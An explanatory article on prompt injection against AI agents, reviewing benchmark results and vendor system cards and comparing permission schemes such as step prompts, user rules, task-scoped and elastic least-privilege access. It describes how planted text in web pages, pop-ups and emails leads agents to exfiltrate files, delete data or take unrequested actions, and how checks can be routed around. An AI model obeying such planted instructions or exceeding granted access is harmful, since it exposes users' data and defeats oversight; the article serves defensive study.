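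A sandbox could have limited the damage in both cases. If it had excluded the secrets file, Copilot couldn't have opened the file, whichever model Auto had picked. A sandbox around Claude Desktop's commands could have confined the installed package to a few folders, though the extension could still have sent instructions. It would also have hindered people who use the app to work across all their files, which is presumably why so many run agents without one.

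Since September 2026, administrators on Copilot's Business and Enterprise plans have also been able to exclude files so that Copilot CLI won't use them as context, according to GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026). An exclusion might have kept the passwords away from the model. It is a weaker guarantee than a sandbox, though, because it doesn't necessarily stop a program started by the agent from opening the excluded files.

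The easiest measure on Heaton's list is to keep production passwords off laptops, which requires no change to the agent's settings. The passwords go in a secrets manager, a separate service that releases them only to the systems that need them, and laptops hold only credentials for test systems. With this in place, Adversa's page could still have fooled the agent, and the file could still have reached the server in 28 seconds, but the credentials in it would have opened only a test database.

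## How often planted instructions succeed in tests

Adversa's test of Copilot CLI used a single web page. Researchers measure how vulnerable agents are more generally by running hundreds of different attacks under controlled conditions and counting how many succeed.

### What a test consists of

In each test, the agent is given a harmless task, such as installing a program with the help of a forum, and encounters a planted instruction along the way. The researchers then check what happened, for instance whether a file was deleted or sent to a stranger in a chat. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carried out the planted instruction. To avoid harming anyone, researchers usually run the tests on copies of real websites and on a computer that they can reset.

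Two benchmarks presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, also report how often agents attempted harm, because a script that checks for a deleted file misses an agent that tried to delete it and failed. Their main results cover agents from 2025, some of which ran on models from 2024.

### RedTeamCUA: from a web page into the operating system

In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) connected a virtual computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, to copies of a discussion forum, a workplace chat and a file-sharing service. They combined 9 harmless tasks with 24 harmful ones and wrote each pair in four versions, for 864 cases. In some cases, the planted instruction was for the agent to read local files and send the contents out through one of the websites. In others, it was to delete or alter data, stop a system service or fill up the disk.

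The attacker could write only where ordinary users can, such as in a forum comment, and could not see the user's request. But the researchers made the planted text fit the task, so the results apply to an attacker who has made a good guess about what visitors to the page want.

In the main test, each agent started on the page with the planted text and ran every case three times. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once, so the rates are higher than they would be for a single attempt.

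| Agent | Attempted the harm | Completed it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator, user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator, user stops every flagged attack | 14.1% | 7.6% |

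Operator paused to ask the user before critical actions and when it detected a possible prompt injection. The last two rows differ only in what the researchers assumed about that user. Real users fall between the two assumptions, so permission fatigue could raise the success rate as much as fourfold.

The gap between attempts and successes was widest for data theft. No agent sent a local file out through the forum or the file-sharing service, although the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in about half of those cases. In the chat, it tried in 82% of cases and succeeded in 27%. Deleting a file can take one command, but stealing one requires finding it, reading it and posting its contents elsewhere, and these agents often failed partway through.

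That kind of protection disappears as agents improve. Liao and colleagues took 50 of the cases that had worked best and had agents begin at the start of the task, so that they had to find the page themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the harm in 50%, but in 15 of the 50 cases it never reached the planted text. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model from late 2025, reached 83%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, fell back to 50% for a better reason, since it recognised the attack in 25 cases. It carried out the other 25. (Because the researchers chose these cases for their high success, the percentages say little about an average attack.)

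Added defences did not help much on the same 50 cases. Two systems designed to detect planted text found at most 30% of it, and attack success rates were still near 50% when the agents' standing instructions included a warning. Across the wider benchmark, attacks succeeded less often when users made more specific requests, which supports OpenAI's advice to give agents narrow tasks.

### VPI-Bench: instructions in plain view

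The second benchmark, *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), used planted instructions that were visible on the screen. They appeared in pop-ups on copies of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, and in messages and emails on two other sites. A person would usually notice them, but the researchers assumed that the user had handed over the task and stopped watching.

About a quarter of the 306 cases involved instructions to take unauthorised actions, such as changing files, running commands or sending messages. A fifth involved instructions to disclose private data, and the rest involved both. Two of the eight agents controlled a whole computer, and the other six worked only in a browser. Each cell below gives the share of cases in which the agent attempted the harm, followed by the share in which it succeeded.

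| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer | 48% / 32% | 59% / 37% | 19% / 17% | 59% / 46% | 39% / 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer | 6% / 4% | 18% / 12% | 1% / 0% | 54% / 51% | 46% / 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98% | 100% / 97% | 23% / 17% | 42% / 37% |
| GPT-5, browser | 100% / 97% | 100% / 84% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 77% | 57% / 50% |
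| GPT-4o, browser | 100% / 88% | 100% / 84% | 95% / 49% | 67% / 60% | 45% / 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser | 100% / 97% | 100% / 84% | 95% / 84% | 87% / 73% | 57% / 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, browser | 100% / 74% | 98% / 86% | 100% / 88% | 63% / 53% | 50% / 30% |
| DeepSeek V3, browser | 100% / 79% | 100% / 75% | 100% / 83% | 80% / 70% | 57% / 42% |

The second number in each pair understates the damage because an agent could do harm without completing the whole task. If the planted text included instructions to upload a private file and delete the original, an agent that only uploaded the file had still leaked it.

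Claude 3.7 Sonnet obeyed every pop-up on Amazon in the browser program and under a third in Anthropic's computer-use program. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic's extra defences. They may be right, but the two kinds of agent were tested on different cases, and on Messenger the model obeyed more often in the computer-use program.

The results depended heavily on the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the harm in 97% of cases when it was replying to emails, but in 17% when it was only summarising them. This is probably because an instruction to send something fits in better when the task already involves writing messages. Those are also the tasks for which users have to grant sending rights.

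Three language models read records of what each agent did and decided the outcomes by majority vote. They agreed with human reviewers on 98% of attempts and 95% of completions, so a difference of a few points between agents means little. Liao and colleagues preferred to measure success with scripts because planted text can also mislead a judging model.

### What the laboratories publish for newer models

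The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1. For browser use, Anthropic ran 110 scenarios with 10 attempts each, using attacks that professional testers had developed against an older Claude model. For computer use, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios.

Anthropic's first safeguard, called probes, scans incoming content for planted instructions before the model acts on it. Auto mode adds a second check that blocks dangerous actions. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded when the models were set to reason before acting.

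| Model | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode | Computer use, no probes | Computer use, probes |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% | 2.25% | 1.46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% | 2.50% | 1.93% |

These rates are far lower than those of earlier models. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test without safeguards. Settings still affect the rates. Turning off reasoning raised Opus 5's computer-use rate without probes from 0.18% to 3.57%.

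A planted instruction may succeed against a different model from the one the user picked, because Fable 5.1 passes some requests to older Claude models when a filter detects possible hacking or dangerous biology. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came in sessions where this had happened.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a new weakness to malicious text that users paste into the chat. Anthropic's advice to developers, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists pasted text among the model's differences from Opus 5. Like the orders added to a Muse user's dictation, such text reaches the model as part of the user's message. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos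 5.2* (2026) reviews its system card, which has a section on prompt injection.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's August 2026 figures for its GPT-5.6 models show that instructions hidden in material the agent processed succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks, which the attacker types as the user, succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. The rates for hidden instructions are averages across OpenAI's test environments, so they don't show how the models do in browser or computer use specifically. The figures also describe an older generation of models, since OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September.

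Anthropic's card includes results from the security company Gray Swan for Gemini 3.7 Flash, an earlier Google model. Planted instructions succeeded against it within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time. That figure combines coding, tools and computer use, and doesn't separate the effect of Google's safeguards from that of the model.

### Why a league table would mislead

Anthropic's 2.64% and OpenAI's 3.77% are not directly comparable, because the companies used different attacks and tasks, and a model tends to do worse against attacks developed specifically for it. Companies can also report either the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one did. For Fable 5.1 in computer use, two successful attempts produced a rate of 0.07% by attempt and 14% by scenario.

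A model's score can change even on the same company's test. The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on Gray Swan's test. In the later card, after Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, the figure was 4.8%. Gray Swan also found that some earlier results labelled as having no reasoning came from runs that used it.

Gray Swan's test allows a better comparison because it uses a common pool of 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 24% to 53% of the time against most of the other companies' models. Gray Swan tested Claude without safeguards specific to prompt injection, whereas the other models may have had some. Anthropic chose which results to publish, but the gap is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference. The rate for Fable 5.1 was higher, at 4.1%,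 in computer use alone.

### One percent, a hundred times

Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.5's attack success rate of about 1% in the browser was still a meaningful risk. One reason is that the risk accumulates over repeated attacks. If an agent obeys a planted instruction in 1% of encounters, and each encounter is independent, its chance of getting through 100 encounters safely is 0.99^100, or about 37%. That leaves a 63% chance that at least one attack succeeds. At a rate of 0.1%, it would take about 1,000 encounters to reach the same level of risk.

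An encounter here means a page or message that contains a planted instruction. Most pages and messages contain none, and the benchmarks don't measure how many do, so the 63% can't be turned into a risk per week of browsing.

Encounters aren't independent either. If they were, the 17.8% rate for Opus 4.6 would have meant an 86% chance of at least one success within ten attempts and near certainty by the 200th. The measured rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed in others however often the attacker tried. A user whose agent keeps meeting a trick that doesn't work on it is therefore safer than the calculation implies, but may lose data the first time the agent meets one that does.

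Many people use the same model, so planted instructions that work on it could affect many of them on the same day. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim.

A low success rate can depend heavily on the attacker. In a coding test with 40 scenarios, Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 without probes. A stronger version, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same scenarios, or 18.21% with probes. Anthropic reasonably considers this a very permissive test, because the attacker had trained on the scenarios, whereas a real attacker rarely knows the target's setup and risks detection with each attempt.

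The zeros for auto mode call for similar caution. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would still be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7% of scenarios. The scenarios weren't a random sample, and the attacks were written with an older model in mind. OpenAI says of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

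### A success rate doesn't measure the harm

Each success counts equally in these statistics, whether the agent changed a harmless setting or sent out a folder of passwords, so the percentages don't show how severe the attacks were. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

As with Muse, the harm depends mostly on the access the agent held. For example, an agent that follows a planted instruction only once in 1,000 encounters could still expose years of correspondence in a single failure if it has Full Disk Access and the user's signed-in mail. An agent that follows one once in 20 encounters fails 50 times as often, but if it can only read a folder of receipts and has no network connection, it has little to reveal and no direct way to send it.

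Access also affects whether an attempt succeeds. The computer-use agents in VPI-Bench could open any file and run commands, so when they tried to follow a planted instruction and failed, it was mostly because they lacked the skill. Newer models are more capable, so limits on access, such as a sandbox, matter more.

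## Research on better permissions: predicting, writing and narrowing them

The harm a misled agent can do depends mostly on its access, so it makes sense to give it less. Deciding how much to give is hard because an agent's needs change with every request. Researchers have tried predicting what each user would allow, letting users write rules in advance, and working out a short-lived permission from the task.

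### Why asking once is too broad and asking every time fails

An app can ask for permission when the user installs it or when it first needs something. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* why neither approach suits an agent. An agent's needs become clear only during the task, so permission granted at installation has to cover anything it might need. Someone who wants help booking one flight ends up granting access to their whole mailbox, calendar and saved payment cards.

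Asking the user at every step keeps each grant small, but it is likely to cause permission fatigue. To book a flight, an agent may need a name, a date of birth, travel dates, a passport number and a payment card, and approving each one could take the user as much effort as booking by hand.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence that users approve without reading, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when a request is worth reading.

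Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 testers. Partway through a coding session, a research company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits permission fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why more than four in five testers missed the command early on. Many people may never read such prompts or not understand them. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic used the result to promote its automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

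Fatigue also leads people to get rid of the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to do this: a sandbox, which takes work to configure, and a setting that disables every prompt. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with that setting on. A system that prompts for everything can therefore protect people less than one that seldom prompts.

### Predicting what the user would say

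Wu and colleagues wanted software to answer most permission requests for the user, so they first studied how people decide. They recruited 205 adults in the United States, excluded two for invalid responses, and asked the rest to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. The researchers had prepared 65 requests from eight areas of life, such as travel, health and finance, and worked out which data each request needed.

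Each participant answered 20 permission questions. For each piece of data, they could always share it, share it this time only, refuse it this time only, or never share it. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of the data in entertainment requests but only 22.2% in finance. They overshared far more often than they undershared. Nobody gave exactly the access that every request needed, and fewer than one in five did so for at least 90% of the data. Participants shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and more than a third of the time even when they had correctly judged it unnecessary. A person's past decisions are therefore a poor guide to what is safe, though they may predict what that person will decide next.

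The prediction system combines a language model with collaborative filtering, a method also used to recommend products and films. The language model uses the user's earlier decisions and details such as age, education and attitude to privacy. Collaborative filtering finds people who made similar choices and predicts that the user will choose as they did. Wu and colleagues gave the most confident of these predictions to the language model as extra examples.

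The system correctly predicted 85.1% of 7,563 decisions by 181 participants. Participants allowed sharing in 69% of these decisions, so a program that always predicted yes would have scored 69%. Without any of the user's past decisions, the system scored 66.9%, slightly worse than always predicting yes. With decisions from one to four earlier requests, it scored 77.7%.

Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but wrongly allowing sharing is worse for the user than wrongly refusing it. After a wrong refusal, the agent may have to ask the user or leave the task unfinished, whereas a wrong "allow" gives someone data that the user wanted to withhold, and no later correction can get it back. The system wrongly allowed sharing in 15.2% of the cases where participants had chosen "never", or about 350 of 2,319. At that rate, an agent that came across 20 pieces of data a month that its user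 wanted to withhold would share about three of them.

The system made fewer of these mistakes when it decided only the requests it was confident about. Accuracy then rose to 94.4%, but the system decided only 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user. It also did badly on some of the most sensitive data. For payment details, it was right only 59.1% of the time, mostly because it refused too often. For employment details and travel history, it allowed 28.6% of what users wanted to withhold.

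Permission decisions would probably be harder to predict in real use. The test included only "always" and "never" answers, which on average made up less than half of participants' choices. It left out the cases where people wanted to decide again next time, which are likely to be the least predictable. Participants also made their decisions about imaginary data. Wu and colleagues call the system a proof of concept and expect users to make the uncertain decisions themselves.

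Prediction also offers limited protection against planted instructions. The system bases its predictions on the user's request, the type of data and the tool requesting it, but not on the text that led the agent to seek the data. If a user always allows a travel tool to see their passport number, the system will probably allow it again when a planted instruction triggers the request.

### Letting users write the rules

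When users write their own permission rules, software doesn't have to guess what they want. Yan (2026) tested whether such rules protect people better than the alternatives in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport.

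Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request, including attempts to buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet and read the user's private messages.

One group of participants approved or refused every action. For another group, a language model had approved eight actions in advance and left ten for the participant to decide, including all seven that nobody had requested. Before the day began, the remaining participants set each of four rules to "allow", "ask" or "never". The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

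| | User approves everything | Model reviews first | User writes rules |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

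The people who wrote rules blocked the least. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved everything (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference wasn't statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

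The rules failed mainly because they left most decisions to be made during the day. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, and when asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The categories were partly to blame. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride, while an "allow" rule would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. But this doesn't explain the choices about private information. Participants hadn't requested any of the attempts to read it, so a "never" rule wouldn't have blocked anything they asked for, yet 23 of 35 chose "ask". They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, and they probably thought it safer to keep the decision open.

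Among participants whom the assistant asked for permission to read private messages, 73.9% of those who had written rules said yes, compared with 35.3% of those who had to approve every request. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already been careful. Yan's study can't establish this, because rule writers who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompt, so the count left out some of the people most likely to refuse. That explains only part of the gap, since 19 of all 35 rule writers (54%) let the assistant read the messages.

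Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. All 31 rule writers who were asked about an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight approved it, and many people would welcome such a call. Excluding that call, the rule writers still approved 61% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 32% in the group that was asked about every action.

Participants had no real money or messages at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment ended, although the gap was similar in the original random sample. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so users may not notice when their rules protect them poorly.

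A real product would also need software to work out which rule applies to which tool. Yan built this separately, using a language model to classify tools by their names and descriptions. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced this to 11%. Yan didn't test descriptions written to deceive the classifier, and concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

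Yan suggests turning repeated answers into narrower rules. For instance, if a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the software could offer to allow those and keep asking about new recipients. That would reduce prompts without allowing all messages.

### A permission that ends with the task

Cai, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Who Grants the Agent Power?*, propose giving permissions to the task instead of the agent. Their system, AgentSentry, sits between an agent and the phone it operates, and grants task-scoped permissions in four steps:

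1. It turns the user's request into a structured description of what the user wants.
2. It selects rules for that kind of task from ready-made security templates. Each rule specifies the agent, the resource, the operation and the context, which ties the rule to this task and sets how long it lasts.
3. It intercepts every action the agent attempts and checks for a rule that allows it. If there is none, AgentSentry blocks the action.
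4. It withdraws the permissions when the task ends.

Cai and colleagues tested AgentSentry on an Android emulator, a simulated phone on a computer. The user asked the agent to register for an app, which required a verification code from an email. The same email contained a planted instruction to send the user's private mail to an attacker. The agent followed the planted instruction when it ran without AgentSentry. When AgentSentry was running, the agent still read the code and completed the registration, but AgentSentry blocked the attempt to send mail because its rules allowed only reading mail, and only from expected senders.

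The AgentSentry paper is a three-page workshop paper with one task and one attack. It doesn't report an attack success rate or how many ordinary tasks the rules would have blocked by mistake, so it shows only that the method can work. Someone also has to write templates for everything people might ask. Phone agents act by tapping the screen, and the paper doesn't explain how AgentSentry recognises that a particular tap will send an email.

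*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers tie permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity, and that any increase in permissions require explicit authorisation.

### Copying a booking code under three permission models

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to copy a booking code from a hotel's email into the hotel's online check-in form. The agent has to search the mailbox, open the email, open the check-in page, enter the code and submit the form.

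| | Standing grant | Prompt at each step | Task-scoped permission |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Mail the agent can read | The whole mailbox | Whatever the traveller approves | Recent messages from the hotel |
| Mail the agent can send | Anything, to anyone | Whatever the traveller approves | None |
| When access ends | When someone removes it | After each step | When the agent submits the form |
| Prompts for this task | None | Five | None, or one to confirm the rules |
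| Planted request to forward the mailbox | Succeeds if the model obeys | Succeeds if the model obeys and the traveller approves | Fails even if the model obeys |

The standing grant is the most convenient because the traveller connected the mailbox months ago and now sees no prompts. But it gives the agent access to years of correspondence for this small errand, and the agent keeps that access afterwards.

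If the agent has to ask permission at each step, it can access much less, although even a mailbox search may show it parts of unrelated messages. But the traveller then has to answer five prompts for a job that takes a minute by hand.

Suppose an attacker has broken into the hotel's mail account and added an instruction to the confirmation email, telling the agent to forward the user's whole mailbox to an outside address. Under the standing grant, whether the mailbox is forwarded depends entirely on whether the model follows the instruction.

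Under step-by-step approval, the traveller sees an extra prompt about emailing a stranger. Anyone who reads it has good reason to refuse, since checking in doesn't involve sending email. But the prompt appears among several harmless ones, and Anthropic's testers mostly approved a dangerous command in that situation.

A task-scoped permission works even if the traveller isn't paying attention. The model may still follow the planted instruction, but it can't send mail, and it can read messages only from the hotel. If the attacker had put the instruction in an email from another address, the agent wouldn't have read it.

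Some misuse is still possible because the agent needs to read the hotel's messages and write on the check-in page. A planted instruction could make it enter the wrong code or copy personal details from the hotel's earlier emails into a comment box. A stricter rule could limit the agent to entering one value in one field, but someone would have to think of that in advance.

The remaining damage is small here because the task needs little access. Task-scoped permission protects least when the task requires powerful access. The agent needs permission to send mail if the traveller asks it to answer all the hotel's questions, and permission to delete mail if asked to tidy the inbox, in which case a planted instruction could make it delete the wrong messages.

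### When the task is vague or the policy is wrong

Most requests are less clear than the check-in request. "Sort out my trip", for example, could involve the calendar, a credit card, the passport scan and messages to three people, and the software has to infer which of these the user meant.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests how well language models predict which permissions a task needs. The dataset has 600 office tasks, each labelled with the permissions it needs from a list of 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of them and tested it on the other 100. The trained model granted an unnecessary permission in 23% of the test tasks and withheld a necessary one in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, given only a few examples, granted an unnecessary permission in 42% and withheld a necessary one in 11%. Noyan had decided in advance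 that a model should withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks before its decisions are enforced, and neither model met that threshold.

Even imperfect guesses can remove a lot of unnecessary access. When riskier permissions were given more weight, limits for each department reduced exposure by 27.9% compared with granting all 15 permissions. Adding the small model's guesses raised the reduction to 84.4%, but that figure includes permissions withheld by mistake, and all the tasks came from one fictional company.

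*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes another system, PAuth, which authorises only the operations that a task implies. If the agent attempts anything else, PAuth alerts the user instead of silently refusing. Its developers found no existing benchmark that directly tested task-scoped authorisation, so they adapted one, but they first had to clean up the task descriptions, which users won't do for their own requests.

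An attacker may also be able to influence the policy. AgentSentry is partly protected because it derives its rules from the user's request before the agent opens the email. But users sometimes paste a stranger's text into a request, and a task can change partway through. If the hotel's email contains a link to a portal instead of a code, the agent needs a new permission, and by then it has read the rest of the email. Noyan warns that a classifier will grant too much if an attacker has manipulated the task description. That is one reason to set fixed department limits that the classifier can't exceed.

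Checking whether each action helps with the task doesn't solve this either. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an action's relevance to a task doesn't by itself give the agent permission to take it. An email could claim that the hotel will activate the code only after the traveller uploads a passport scan. Uploading the scan would then look relevant to checking in, although the traveller never agreed to it.

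Users could correct some bad policies if they could see and change them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. None fully combined low effort for users, formally defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgment. Commercial agents were better at letting users change permissions, but they didn't always end them. In Claude Cowork, an old session kept its folder permissions, and the agent could use them again when the user reopened the session.

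### Elastic least privilege

An agent may need more access as a task goes on. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose giving the agent a small baseline of permissions and letting it temporarily add others within limits set by its owner. In their example, it can keep an added read permission for up to 60 minutes and an added write permission for up to 20. Added permissions use up a budget that slowly refills, and the agent loses all the added permissions when the budget runs out.

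The price depends on how powerful the permissions are and how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The forbidden combination is text from strangers, private data, and a way to send information out or change something outside. The software adds up the weights and multiplies the total by 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the combination already present. With one of the three elements, the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The software always refuses the third. Repeated requests also raise the price.

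Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that has already read strangers' comments on a public project. Permission to read the project's code counts as 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write would also let the agent send information out, so reading and writing together count as (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute.

The agent sees these prices before it chooses what to do. It can read the code first, request write access once it knows what to change, and give up both permissions when it has finished. In a simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the idea, this costs 93 units, compared with 240 for holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start. Nobody has yet tested whether real agents would respond to the prices this way.

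The system also keeps a record of what an agent has read, even after the agent's permission to read it ends. Otherwise, an agent could read private mail, give up access to the mailbox and then gain permission to publish while the mail was still in its context.

Because of that memory, the system would refuse the booking code's task unless the owner approved an exception. The mailbox contains private data and text from strangers, and the check-in form sends information out, so the task needs all three forbidden elements. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can block legitimate work. The traveller would still get a prompt, but only one, just before information was sent out.

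The budget limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, but not necessarily the harm it can do. In a simulated attack, a misled coding agent obtained access to eight private projects for 11 to 18 minutes each before its budget ran out. The rule against the forbidden combination prevented it from publishing the code. Without that rule, the budget would have offered little protection, because publishing the code takes only seconds.

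### Checks that cover every route

Any of these systems can fail if the agent has another way to do the same thing. For example, a policy might stop the agent from sending mail through the traveller's mail app, but if the agent can also use a browser where the traveller is signed in to the same account, it could forward messages from there. Parkinson and colleagues assume that every route passes through their system, and call this their most demanding assumption.

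Where the check runs also matters. Pirch and colleagues suggest treating the language model like an untrusted user of an operating system, and the agent program like the kernel, which decides what users may access. None of the four agents they tested separated the two properly. All four enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code might also be able to disable the file check. Running the check in a separate process with higher privileges would make this harder.

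Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue for checking every tool call when the agent makes it, instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. They also point out that checking calls one at a time doesn't limit what many permitted actions add up to. Permission to read messages from one hotel exposes very little. But an assistant that gets a hundred such permissions over a few months may read much of the mailbox, and if it has long-term memory, it may keep what it read after each permission has ended.
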